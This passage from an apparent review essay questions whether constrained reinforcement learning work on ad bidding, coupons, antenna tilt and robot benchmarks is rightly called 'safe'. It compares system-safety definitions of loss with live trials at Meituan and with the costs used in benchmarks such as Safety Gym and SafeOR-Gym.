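*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss much more broadly. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out how a system could cause losses, including when every part does what its designers intended. A loss involves "something of value to stakeholders", who may be users, producers, operators or customers. Examples include death, injury, property damage, failed missions, damaged reputations, leaked information and dissatisfied customers. Stakeholders may add anything else they find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under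 the worst outside conditions. A plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even if the wind blows the gas away from the nearest town.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) begins an example list of losses for a car with death or serious injury, and damage to the vehicle or to objects outside it. It then adds loss of the transport mission and loss of customer satisfaction.

### Failed missions and stranded ferries

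These lists give some support to authors who call a commercial limit a safety constraint. One of Leveson and Thomas's hazards is a satellite that cannot collect scientific data, and the only loss they link to it is mission failure. They also describe a day when car ferries in Washington state were stuck because a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The motion of the ferries triggered the device, and the cars could not be removed until enough tow trucks arrived. Leveson and Thomas include this story among aircraft accidents, although the damage seems to have been mostly delay and expense.

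Other safety specialists count losses just as broadly. Slides on the general definition of safety from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, list damage to reputation, legal entanglements and a delayed product launch among the losses an accident can cause. Rising and Leveson (2018) define safety as freedom from "undesired and unplanned loss events". Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, discuss the 2008 financial crisis alongside the *Challenger* space shuttle explosion and a radiation machine that killed hospital patients, because in all three cases people underestimated or hid known risks.

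To a lesser extent, AI policy also takes this broad view of loss. The International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts produced in 2025, includes "costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings" among the things a safe AI system avoids. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, quotes this definition and criticizes it for concentrating on a model's outputs, but does not object to its mention of cost.

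Safety engineers also use the idea of a constraint. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, treats safety as enforcing constraints on a system's behaviour, for example that the pressure in a reactor must never exceed a certain value. A CMDP can express a similar limit, so Ray and colleagues were right to see a resemblance.

However, this breadth may belong more to STPA than to the word "safety". Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to decide first whether to use STPA only for "traditional safety goals" or also for security, privacy and performance. They describe air traffic control as managing two properties, throughput and safety, which would make no sense if every valuable outcome were a form of safety. Leveson's 2026 paper explains safety in passing as "preventing losses", but later says that the approach also covers losses beyond "those usually associated with safety".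 An author who limits advertising losses can cite the broad sense of the word, but Leveson seems to use a narrower one too.

### The work before the threshold

In STPA, analysts first identify the stakeholders, ask what each of them values, and turn the answers into numbered losses, which they can rank. They then list hazards and note which losses each one could cause. They reverse each hazard to get a constraint. For example, if the hazard is that aircraft fly too close together, the constraint is that they must stay a minimum distance apart. Next they draw a model of who or what controls each part of the system, look for control actions that could lead to a hazard, and work out why those actions might occur.

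For an advertising platform, the first list might contain four losses:

- L-1: An advertiser earns back less than it asked for.
- L-2: A viewer loses money to a fraudulent advertiser.
- L-3: Viewers' personal data leak.
- L-4: The platform loses income.

One hazard might be that the platform bids using outdated sales figures, which could lead to L-1 and L-4. The constraint would require the platform to detect old figures and stop bidding. Another might be that the platform shows advertisements nobody has checked, which could lead to L-2. A threshold on return on investment covers only L-1. It also measures the loss itself, whereas a hazard is a condition engineers can look for before the loss occurs.

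Lin and colleagues' advertising paper is closer to STPA than a typical robot simulation is on the question of who sets the limit. Its threshold comes from the advertiser, a stakeholder whose own money is at risk. Ray and colleagues call the threshold "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting that somebody chooses before training, and a simulated robot has no co-workers who could be consulted about it. The objection that authors skip the preliminary steps applies to both kinds of work.

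The Department of Defense also has two requirements that a CMDP lacks. Each risk must be rated high, serious, medium or low based on its severity and probability, and a representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. A hazard that could kill someone rates at least medium unless engineers eliminate it, while a monetary loss under $100,000 never rates above medium, however often it happens.

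The department's first choice is a design in which the hazard doesn't exist. If that is impossible, engineers should reduce the risk by changing the design, then by adding protective features, then by installing warnings, and only then by relying on procedures and training. A Lagrangian method leaves the harmful action available and penalizes the agent for taking it. Hasturk and colleagues don't call their hydrogen planner safe, but it is arguably closer to what the department prefers, because it can choose only deliveries that the vehicles and storage allow.

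A limit can contribute to an accident even while it works as designed. Leveson describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. To keep liquid out of the flare, which disposes of waste gas, an automatic system closed the route to it, which also trapped gas in the reactor. The operators kept heating the reactor because they thought it was starting up too slowly and nobody had told them how fast the temperature was rising. The pressure rose until the reactor exploded, and the blast and burning pellets hit two people. The protection system would still have scored perfectly on a test that counted only how often liquid entered the flare.

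*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to machine learning. It cites Achiam's Constrained Policy Optimization as a theoretical effort to build constraints into training, and adds that a workable, scalable solution was not yet available. Better algorithms could solve that problem, but Dobbe's more basic objection is that safety is a property of a whole system, including its users and the organisation that runs it. In the 2025 paper, Dobbe gives the example of a facial recognition program that helps someone persecute people by identifying them reliably. Conversely, an unreliable weather forecast need not endanger a flight, because pilots get updated measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that people have to set safety goals for the whole system first and then translate them into requirements for the model, whereas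 an author who starts with a cost function works in the opposite order.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, test a well-known 2016 list of AI safety problems against real accidents. The list includes safe exploration, which Ray and colleagues later took up. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian, and the operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved, but rarely did. According to Dobbe's 2022 chapter, US investigators gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" among the reasons behind it. Adding a cost for collisions to the car's training would not have made the managers review operators more often. Raji and Dobbe want the people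 a system affects to help decide its safety requirements, instead of leaving those decisions to a few developers and entrepreneurs.

Kroll and colleagues extend the criticism to benchmarks. They argue that a model's safety or fairness score is necessary for responsible design but, because it measures only one component, does not establish that the system is safe. As an example, they cite Boeing, which offered regulators a subsystem's good record in a military tanker as sufficient evidence that it was safe in the 737 MAX. The subsystem differed in important ways in the new aircraft, nobody told the pilots, and fatal crashes followed. By the same reasoning, an algorithm's record with advertising budgets is weak evidence of how it would control a robot.

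Their healthcare example shows how a sum of money can misrepresent harm. A program that allocated extra care used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not foresee that their choice of measure would introduce it.

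The critics' demands would be excessive for much of this research. Someone testing a new way to update a Lagrange multiplier has little need to interview factory workers first. Even a thorough analysis may not produce a complete list. Leveson reports that experts who examined a fertiliser plant with an older method, HAZOP, recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for a valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The criticism is strongest when an author presents a satisfied constraint as proof that a system is safe.

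### An injury, a lost sum and an unspent budget

The definitions treat three possible problems differently: a worker gets injured, a customer loses money through a bidding program, and a firm ends a campaign with part of its advertising budget unspent.

| Source | Worker's injury | Customer's lost money | Unspent advertising budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Harm | Unclear | Not harm |
| Department of Defense | Mishap | Probably not a mishap | Not a mishap |
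| Leveson and Thomas | Loss | Loss, if stakeholders name it | Loss, if stakeholders name it |

The loss of a customer's money is hard to classify. Guide 51 doesn't specify whether it counts as damage to property. The military standard mentions loss of property, which, read literally, could include money, but it defines monetary loss only as a consequence of a mishap. Neither document defines when a financial loss becomes a danger to health.

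Dobbe describes a Dutch scandal that shows why that matters. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, and a risk classification system played a part. Many families went deeply into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. Some couples divorced, and some people killed themselves. Dobbe argues that the designers should have considered what a false accusation would do to a family's finances and health. On the military scale, a $50,000 debt would be a negligible monetary loss, because the scale suits aircraft and ships better than household budgets. A customer's lost money can therefore be a serious safety matter, depending on who the customer is and how much they can afford to lose. A large advertiser that misses its target for a week suffers far less harm than those families did.

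The unspent budget is the hardest to count as a loss, because nothing was damaged and the firm still has the money. Under STPA, the firm could list the missed sales as a failed mission, but the analysts could rank that loss far below an injury. A CMDP with a spending limit doesn't treat underspending as a violation.

Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines *safety* as freedom from unacceptable risk "to the outside" from the units under consideration. If the unit is an advertising platform, its customers are outside and its own budget is inside. If the unit is only the bidding program, the platform's budget is outside too. Whether a risk to the budget counts as a safety risk therefore depends on where the analyst draws the boundary.

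The entry also notes that the meaning of "safety" can change completely in compounds such as "safety belt", which might justify the term "safety budget". But it refers readers to Guide 51 for advice on using the word. Guide 51 recommends naming the objective wherever possible, for example a "protective helmet" instead of a "safety helmet", and a "slip resistant" floor covering instead of a "safe" one. Following that advice, an advertising paper would use the term "spending limit" or "return target", and a robotics paper would use "collision limit".

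## Field trials in advertising, coupons and mobile networks

Most safe RL experiments take place in simulators, so trials on a working business are valuable evidence. Meituan has run two on its advertising system, both with algorithms presented as safe RL. In each trial, the new algorithm missed fewer of the advertisers' return targets than the algorithms it was compared with. These results are weak evidence about physical danger, however, because a return target behaves very differently from a limit on collisions.

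### Two trials at Meituan

Lin and colleagues call their algorithm TREBI, short for Trajectory-based REal-time Budget Inference. They train it on old records because they consider live training too risky. A diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, first learns which sequences of states and actions are typical of the records. When the program has to bid, the model generates possible continuations, and TREBI steers them towards high payments and away from violations. In theory, the best distribution over sequences is

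$$q^*(\tau)\;\propto\;p(\tau)\,e^{\alpha R(\tau)}\qquad\text{for every sequence with } C(\tau)\le b.$$

A sequence $\tau$ whose total cost $C(\tau)$ exceeds the threshold $b$ gets a probability of zero. Every other sequence has its probability in the records, $p(\tau)$, multiplied by a factor that grows with its total reward $R(\tau)$. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the algorithm favours reward, and the sign $\propto$ means the results are then scaled to add up to one. The paper bases its claim to satisfy the constraint "with probability one in theory" on this formula. The guarantee is weaker in practice, because the working version has to estimate costs and replaces the zero with a large penalty.

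Lin and colleagues trained TREBI on about 1.9 billion bidding records from 42,376 advertisers, then ran it and four other algorithms on the platform for 10 days. They evaluated the results on about 486 million records from 29,660 advertisers. An episode consists of one advertiser's successful bids on one day. They switched each advertiser between algorithms during the trial so that no algorithm got the easier advertisers.

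One competing method was the one Zhang, Tang and colleagues proposed for coupons in *BCORLE(λ)* (2021). BCQ-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to an algorithm that learns from previously collected data, had the highest violation rate. Payments under the other methods are reported as changes from its level.

| Algorithm | Advertisers' total payments | Violation rate | Threshold used in training |
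|---|---|---|---|
| TREBI | +7.15% | 14.69% | Adapts to each advertiser |
| BCORLE(λ) | +1.55% | 18.66% | Adapts to each advertiser |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0 | 22.94% | One average value |
| CPQ | −0.76% | 20.75% | One average value |
| BCQ-Sauté | −2.55% | 21.49% | Adapts to each advertiser |

The gain of 7.15 per cent somewhat overstates TREBI's advantage. Thresholds on the platform ranged from 20 to around 2,000, but Lin and colleagues trained BCQ-Lagrangian and CPQ only on the mean, because retraining them for every threshold was impractical. In the fairer comparison, with BCORLE(λ), TREBI collected about 5.5 per cent more and had about a fifth fewer violations. BCORLE(λ) was also a strong baseline, since it had placed the bids for 60 per cent of the advertisers in the training data.

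In the second trial, Wu and colleagues tested Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), their remedy for cost estimates that fall on the wrong side of the threshold. CAL trains several neural networks to estimate the total cost and adds a margin that grows when they disagree:

$$\hat{Q}^{\text{UCB}}=\text{mean}+k\cdot\text{standard deviation}.$$

Suppose four networks estimate the cost at 20, 24, 26 and 30, and the threshold is 26. The mean is 25, which is below the threshold. With $k=0.5$, the cautious estimate is about 26.8, so the algorithm treats the constraint as violated. A second component of CAL damps the swings that occur when a policy is close to the threshold.

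Wu and colleagues ran the trial for four weeks with 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bidding records. Each algorithm could update its policy only once a week, so a bad policy would have stayed in use for seven days.

| Algorithm | Payment score, week 4 | Violation rate, week 3 | Violation rate, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 226.37 | 18.15% | 17.26% |
| CUP | 95.80 | 20.88% | 19.50% |
| SAC-PIDLag | 58.22 | 23.12% | 23.07% |
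| CVPO | 51.06 | 21.38% | 20.52% |
| WCSAC | 25.61 | 22.57% | 22.70% |

CAL came first on both measures, but the size of its lead in payments is unclear because Wu and colleagues rescaled the payment scores to protect company data. WCSAC scored exactly 0 in week 3 although it met more than three quarters of the targets that week, so a score of 0 can't mean that advertisers paid nothing. Likewise, CAL's score of 226 doesn't mean that advertisers paid more than twice as much under CAL as under CUP.

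All ten algorithms had similar violation rates, between about 15 and 23 per cent. The bidding formula may be part of the reason. It multiplies the predicted chance of a click by the predicted chance of a purchase and the predicted value of the sale, then divides by the advertiser's target. If those predictions are 2 per cent, 5 per cent and 60 yuan, the expected revenue is 0.06 yuan, and an advertiser who wants 3 yuan back for every yuan spent should bid 0.02 yuan. The learned policy only multiplies this bid by a number between 0.5 and 1.5. Even at 1.5, the advertiser would get back 2 yuan for every yuan spent if the predictions were right. Much of the protection comes from the formula and the predictions, whichever algorithm sets the multiplier.

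Lin and colleagues motivate their strict constraint with domains where "only one single constraint violation could possibly lead to catastrophic consequences". In their trial, TREBI violated the constraint in about one episode in seven, which they attribute to the size of the platform and the wide variation in thresholds. This rate may be acceptable for a bidding program, because a missed return target is seldom a catastrophe. The trial is not evidence that TREBI is ready for the domains in the paper's introduction, where a violation could mean a robot hitting someone.

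### A constraint that starts out violated

Both papers define the cost as a number that is never negative, and in the advertising task both then use a negative cost. At the start of the day the advertiser sets a target return ρ and a maximum total payment $P$. If $g_t$ is the revenue from the bid at step $t$, the requirement is

$$\frac{\sum_t g_t}{P}>\rho,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \sum_t(-g_t)<-\rho P.$$

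The cost of a successful bid is therefore minus the revenue it brings in, and the threshold is minus the revenue the advertiser wants. With a target of 3 and a maximum payment of 100 yuan, the threshold is −300. The total cost is 0 at the start of the day and −120 after 120 yuan of sales, both above the threshold. The program satisfies the constraint only once sales pass 300 yuan. According to both papers, the constraint starts out violated "and can only be satisfied over time".

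A limit on accidents works the other way round. A robot starts the day having hurt nobody, each accident uses up some of the allowance, and switching the robot off prevents further accidents. If an operator switched off the bidding program at noon, most advertisers would probably stay below their targets. Not bidding at all always satisfies a spending limit but certainly violates Meituan's constraint. An agent that is unsure whether an action is dangerous should usually hold back, but a bidding program that holds back too much cannot reach the target.

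For this reason, Lin and colleagues had to adapt Sauté RL, one of the rival algorithms. The original version gives the agent a large penalty once its safety budget has run out. For the advertising task, they instead gave the agent a large bonus once it reached the revenue target.

The minus sign alone proves little, because the same constraint can be written without it. If a day had exactly 100 auctions and none could bring in more than 10 yuan, the cost of each auction could be 10 minus its revenue, with a threshold of 700 for the day. This cost is never negative, the total starts at zero, below the threshold, and the same policies satisfy the constraint. The constraint still differs from a limit on an ordinary hazard because doing nothing violates it. An agent that never bids incurs a cost of 10 in every auction, or 1,000 in a day. Some real dangers, such as a ship taking on water or an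 untreated infection, also require somebody to act, but the two papers mention other dangers when they explain why safe RL matters.

Good results later in the day can also make up for bad ones earlier. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, do not let success in one episode cancel a violation in another, because avoiding a collision "does not 'repair' a previously-occurred crash". Lin and colleagues' violation rate prevents such cancelling between days, but not within a day.

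Reward and constraint also conflict less in these trials than they usually do in robotics. In Lin and colleagues' simulated tasks, the reward fell as they tightened the threshold. On the advertising platform, every successful bid adds to the payments and may also bring in sales, so it can help with both reward and constraint. The two conflict when the program pays for slots that sell very little. This may be why the algorithm with the fewest violations also collected the most money in both trials. The trials test an algorithm's ability to spend well more than its ability to give up reward for safety.

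Oddly, the formula also divides revenue by the maximum payment, not by what the advertiser actually paid. Suppose the advertiser in the example pays only 50 yuan and sells goods worth 150. Each yuan has brought back 3, as requested, but the formula gives 1.5, which counts as a violation. If Lin and colleagues calculated their violation rate this way, some of the violations were campaigns that gave good value but sold too little. Wu and colleagues say that their algorithm compares payments and revenue directly, although they print the ratio upside down, presumably by mistake.

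### Customers who pay the platform

The best defence of the word "safe" here is that the constraint protects Meituan's customers. The program's reward is what they pay, so without the constraint it would be rewarded for spending their money on slots that bring them nothing. The constraint requires it to meet their targets even when that reduces the platform's income. The word is much easier to justify here than when a firm merely limits its own spending.

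The trials also suggest that customers benefited. For every 100 advertiser-days, TREBI missed about four fewer targets than BCORLE(λ) and eight fewer than BCQ-Lagrangian. Neither paper gives margins of error, but with tens of thousands of advertisers, gaps of that size are unlikely to be due to chance.

A violation rate doesn't measure how much money anyone lost, though. An advertiser who misses the target by 1 per cent counts the same as one who sells nothing. An algorithm that misses 15 per cent of targets by half could easily do more damage than one that narrowly misses 23 per cent. A 7 per cent rise in payments is good for advertisers who met their targets but bad for some of those who did not. The papers report what advertisers paid but not what they earned, so it isn't clear whether advertisers gained as a group.

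Weighting results by spending can also hide missed targets among small advertisers. *HOBA* (2026) describes a live bidding test on 4,982 campaigns in December 2025. Its measure, "Target Cost Achievement", is the share of spending that comes from campaigns that keep the cost of each sale or other customer action within the advertiser's target. If one campaign spends 90,000 yuan and meets its target while nine others spend a total of 10,000 and miss theirs, the score is 90 per cent. The Meituan violation rate counts every advertiser equally, so it is a better measure of whether small businesses are protected, although "Target Cost Achievement" is an exact name for what the platform measures.

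The Meituan trials show, as simulators cannot, that the algorithms handled real auctions, thresholds that customers chose, and predictions that were sometimes wrong, across hundreds of millions of records. This evidence is very useful to a company that wants to automate bidding. It cannot show that the algorithms prevented injuries, because nobody was at risk of injury. To show that they prevented serious financial harm, the researchers would need to report the size of the losses and how well the advertisers could bear them.

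### A coupon budget without the safety label

The rival method BCORLE(λ) had its own field trial, on Alibaba's shopping app Taobao Deals. The app gives each user a coupon worth between 0.5 and 1.1 yuan on the first visit of the day. Zhang and colleagues wanted users to return the next day as often as possible, within an average coupon budget of 4.1 yuan per user per week. In the CMDP, the agent loses a point whenever a user doesn't return the next day, and the cost is the value of the coupon.

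The usual methods learn a new policy each time the Lagrange multiplier λ changes. Zhang and colleagues instead copied every record many times, each with a different λ, and trained one policy that takes λ as an input. They could then pick the λ that brought the cost just under the budget, and pick another if the budget changed, without retraining. Lin and colleagues later wanted the same ability for advertisers.

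Zhang and colleagues compared five methods in a two-week trial in March 2021. All five spent between 4.05 and 4.08 yuan per user per week, almost exactly on budget. With the new method, users opened the app on an average of 5.83 days in the first week, compared with 5.04 days with one of Taobao Deals' existing prediction models. The new method's coupons averaged about 0.70 yuan per visit, compared with 0.81 for the existing model.

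Zhang and colleagues divide CMDPs into three types and reserve "safe RL" for the type in which some states are unsafe. They put coupons under "action constrained" problems, because the budget limits what the agent may give away. They warn of "huge financial loss" if coupons cost too much, but describe this as a financial risk rather than a safety one. The Alibaba group that worked on bidding in 2018 similarly called its limit a budget.

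Two years later, Lin and colleagues listed BCORLE(λ) among works on "safe offline RL", though allocating coupons had not become more dangerous. "Safe offline RL" was the available heading for methods that learn from old data under constraints. A Bo Tang co-wrote the coupon paper while at Alibaba and both Meituan papers while at Meituan. If this is the same person, a researcher who helped to exclude budgets from safe RL in 2021 was calling a similar threshold a "safety budget" in 2023.

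The coupon budget protects only the company. The agent's data includes users' gender, age and location, but no cost function measures whether it treats some groups less generously or encourages people to buy things they can't afford. In the paper's checklist, Zhang and colleagues say they believe there is "no negative societal impact". They may be right about coupons worth a yuan or less, but the trial measured visits and spending, so it could not have detected such harm.

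### Safe experiments on live auctions

In other work on bidding, "safe" describes how a company runs its experiments rather than the constraint a customer sets. *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (2022) collects data from real auctions with an exploration policy that stays inside a "safety zone" built around an existing bidding policy. *Trajectory-wise Iterative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Auto-bidding* (2024) has a paragraph on the "safety of bidding policies" that requires guaranteed performance relative to "a known safe policy". This is the online shop owner's definition again, in which a new policy is safe if it does not earn much less than the old one.

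According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Meta keeps under-trained bidding policies out of live auctions because even a slightly inferior policy can lose millions of dollars within hours. Meta trains entirely on past data and adjusts only a couple of dozen parameters of its existing policy. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) attributes a similar rule to "safety constraints": a policy still in training may not bid on the live system, and only safe exploration policies may collect data there. In the HOBA trial, the researchers introduced their program in phases "to ensure safe and robust validation".

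All these precautions would also make sense for a robot, and people often use "safe" this way, as when an engineer asks whether it is safe to install an update. But the harm here is still a loss of money, and the standard is the company's own past performance.

*Safe Online Bid Optimization with Return on Investment and Budget Constraints* gives a more demanding definition. A program is "η-safe" if the expected number of rounds in which it violates at least one constraint is below η. The goal is a program whose η grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If η were the square root of the number of rounds, for example, the expected number of rounds with a violation would have to stay below 10 in the first 100 (10 per cent) and below 100 in the first 10,000 (1 per cent). A program that kept missing its target one day in seven would not meet this standard.

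A live trial can also report its results without a violation rate. Researchers at Pinterest used reinforcement learning to adjust the settings of an existing bidding controller and compared the adjusted and unadjusted versions for seven days. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026) reports that the cost per click fell by 0.25 per cent while revenue stayed about the same. Readers can judge whether such a small saving matters, and they are unlikely to mistake it for evidence about robot safety.

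### Antennas that must do no worse

In mobile-network research, "safe" often refers to quality of service. Operators can tilt a base station's antennas remotely. Tilting an antenna further down gives a stronger signal over a smaller area and reduces interference with neighbouring cells, but too much tilt leaves some phones without a usable signal.

Two papers by researchers at the equipment maker Ericsson apply safe RL to antenna tilt. Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues (2020), in *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call an action unsafe if it results in "undesired network performance degradation". They write that this risk has kept operators from using reinforcement learning for tilt in real networks. Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues (2020), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation*, define safety as "performing at least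 as well as a baseline" that is known to be acceptable. Both groups' results come from a simulated city network of 7 base stations and 2,000 users rather than a field trial.

Neither method needs a separate cost with a threshold. Vannella and colleagues train their agent on records of the baseline policy. The agent copies the baseline where the records contain few examples of an action in a given situation, and elsewhere it is free to improve on the baseline. Aumayr and colleagues put a "safety shield" between the agent and the network. In one version, the agent and the baseline each propose a change of tilt, a model predicts how the network would perform after each change, and the shield chooses the better one. An agent without the shield initially performed far worse than the baseline. With the shield, it stayed close to the baseline and slightly outperformed it early in training.

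Aumayr and colleagues judge performance by three indicators, for coverage, capacity and signal quality, where a higher number means a greater risk of poor service. The reward combines them:

$$r=-\log\left(1+\text{coverage}^2+\text{capacity}^2+\text{quality}^2\right).$$

If the baseline leads to risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and another tilt leads to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, the squares add up to 0.49 for the baseline and 0.43 for the other tilt. The other tilt therefore gets the higher reward, even though its coverage risk is more than double the baseline's. People in a coverage gap may be unable to call an ambulance, so a limit on such gaps could deserve the name "safety". A combined score does not guarantee such a limit, because better signal quality for some users can offset a missing signal for others.

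In more recent work on mobile networks, *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which tunes networks without reinforcement learning, treats performance and safety as separate functions. A gain in one therefore can't hide a loss in the other, although the safety function may still measure quality of service. *SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO* (2026) aims to save energy in radio networks, where switching equipment to low power too readily can slow or delay users' data. Its constraints come from the service-level agreement (SLA), the operator's promise about quality of service. "SLA-safe" is clearer than "safe" because it names the promise the operator must keep, though "SLA-compliant" would be clearer still.

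### Recommendations that could harm users

A commercial platform can also use the same model to limit harm. Gu and colleagues describe work from 2020 by Singh and colleagues at Google (not the Singh who wrote about battery-operated transmitters) on "healthy recommendation sequences". A recommender system chooses which items to show people, and its reward is their positive feedback. The constraint limits each person's cumulative exposure to health risk, and the platform gives up some positive feedback to meet it.

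Stradi and colleagues mention the same work in a list of requirements that a CMDP can express: cars must not crash, bidding programs must not use up their budgets, and users of recommender systems must not see "offending content". The two descriptions of the harm differ, but in both the person harmed is the one looking at the screen. In Meituan's model, the people who see the advertisements appear only as a source of clicks and purchases.

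Singh and colleagues' method uses conditional value at risk, the average of the worst cases. This is important if harmful exposure is concentrated among a few people. Suppose nine users in ten see one risky item a week and the tenth sees eleven. The overall average is two, which might look acceptable, but the average for the most exposed tenth is eleven. A constraint on the worst cases would make the system change what it shows to those users, who may also be the most vulnerable.

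Even so, exposure to risky items is only a proxy for harm. Somebody has to decide which items are risky, and the same dieting video might be harmless to one viewer and dangerous to another. A low violation rate in a live trial would show that people saw fewer of the items labelled risky. To find out whether they were healthier, researchers would have to follow them for months and compare them with people who used the ordinary system, which is much harder than counting clicks for ten days.

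## What the benchmarks count as a safety cost

Few researchers can test an algorithm on live auctions, so most compare algorithms on benchmarks, which are shared sets of simulated tasks with agreed measures of success. The designers of each task write its reward function and one or more cost functions, so a researcher who uses the task also adopts their view of what is unsafe. In the best-known benchmarks, a cost usually means that a robot has touched or entered something it should have avoided. A newer benchmark also counts overfull storage tanks and late orders as costs.

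### Robots in cluttered rooms

Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released with their 2019 case for constraints, has 18 constrained tasks. Its three robots are Point, which moves on a flat surface, Car, which has two driven wheels, and Doggo, which has four legs. Depending on the task, the robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of places. Each of the nine combinations of robot and task comes in a moderately cluttered version and a very cluttered one, and the layout changes at random every episode. Nine more versions have no constraints, so researchers can check whether a robot can do the job at all.

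The robot can incur a cost from five kinds of object. Hazards are circles on the floor that it must not enter, although nothing physically stops it. Vases are fragile blocks, pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins are fast-moving objects. The fifth kind is any button other than the current goal. Pressing one is arguably a mistake in the task and not a danger to anyone, but it incurs the same cost as running into a gremlin.

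In Ray and colleagues' experiments, the cost of a step is 1 if the robot does anything unsafe, "regardless of source", and 0 otherwise. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost threshold is 25, so the robot may break the rules in up to 2.5 per cent of its steps. Ray and colleagues use a single constraint for all unsafe behaviour, although the software also reports a separate cost for each kind of object, which would let a researcher set a stricter limit on collisions than on pressing the wrong button.

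What counts as unsafe also depends on the version of the task. Knocking into a vase is a violation in the harder version of the goal task but not in the easier one. This is a reasonable way to adjust the difficulty, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are inspired by practical robot safety but don't simulate it exactly.

The benchmarks measure the average return per episode, the average total cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over the whole of training. The cost rate is the most relevant of these to harm, because a robot that learns in the real world can hurt people while it is still learning. It counts costs below the threshold as well as those above it.

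A robot can have a low cost simply because it achieves very little. With the Doggo robot, one Lagrangian algorithm kept its excess cost to about 2 per cent of what an unconstrained algorithm incurred, but its return was about zero. The constrained algorithms had not learned to walk and avoid obstacles at the same time. For this reason, Ray and colleagues report return and cost side by side.

### Speed limits, walls and ghosts

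Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, expanded Safety Gym and tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments. They motivate the work with self-driving cars and healthcare, where a failure can injure someone. Most of their costs also appear in Safety Gym, but two are less directly related to injury.

The first safety cost is speed. Creatures simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo, such as a four-legged "ant", earn more reward the faster they run but must also obey a speed limit. The cost depends on the speed $\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}$, where $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the forward and sideways velocities. In a warehouse, such a limit would protect people walking nearby, but the description of the running task mentions no people or obstacles, so this limit restricts movement without protecting anyone.

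Tetteh and Fleming's worst-case tests suggest that a speed limit is also easier to keep than a rule about hazards. An average over both kinds of task would hide this difference.

The second new cost is for crossing a wall. A robot earns reward by moving along a circle that lies partly beyond the walls, and it incurs a cost when it leaves the "safe area". The task doesn't specify what is outside, so leaving could be dangerous or harmless.

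*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) offers 72 test suites with robots that include a drone, two robot arms and a humanoid. Its additions to Safety Gym's constraints include hazards that float in the air and "ghosts", dangerous zones that move slowly towards the robot. Touching a ghost incurs the same cost as entering a fixed hazard, but ghosts are harder to avoid, and replacing hazards with ghosts significantly raised an unconstrained algorithm's costs with every robot. GUARD therefore varies how hard a violation is to avoid, but not how serious it is.

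Zhao and colleagues write that their eight types of constraint "comprehensively cover the safety requirements encountered in real-world applications". This is too strong, since all eight concern where a robot goes and what it touches. They themselves leave speed control for future work. But they set the target cost to zero, which suits collisions better than an allowance of 25. CPO and the Lagrangian methods had trouble reaching zero, as Ma and colleagues had found in 2021.

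GUARD also has a task called Defense, in which the robot prevents moving targets from entering a protected area. If the area were a school playground and the targets were cars, most people would call this the safety part of the job. GUARD rewards the robot for it and assigns the cost to the robot's own contact with hazards.

### Factories and power stations

In *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, of Purdue University and ExxonMobil, argue that this concentration on robots has left out much of industry. The paper, later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, presents nine environments from operations research, the study of planning problems such as scheduling, stock control and equipment use. They write in the introduction that an overloaded network, a missed maintenance date or a process outside its safe limits can have severe consequences.

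The table lists what incurs a cost in each benchmark suite. The right-hand column is a judgement about what exceeding the cost limit would mean in the real world.

| Environment | What incurs a cost | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Entering hazards; hitting vases, pillars or gremlins; pressing wrong buttons | Collision, property damage or task error |
| Safety-Gymnasium, speed tasks | Running too fast | Rule about movement |
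| Safety-Gymnasium, circle tasks | Crossing a wall | Rule about movement |
| GUARD | Entering or touching hazards and ghosts | Collision or unspecified danger |
| SafeOR-Gym: two plant-scheduling tasks | Stock outside its limits; use of busy equipment; impossible batch sizes | Resource limit or impossible plan |
| SafeOR-Gym: unit commitment | Switching generators or changing their output too quickly; overloading lines | Equipment damage |
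| SafeOR-Gym: grid expansion | Too many generators in a region; unmet demand | Planning limit; loss of supply |
| SafeOR-Gym: blending | Stock outside its limits; filling and emptying a blender at once; products outside specification | Resource limit; plant rule; product quality |
| SafeOR-Gym: inventory | Orders or stock outside their limits; too large a backlog | Resource limit; business target |
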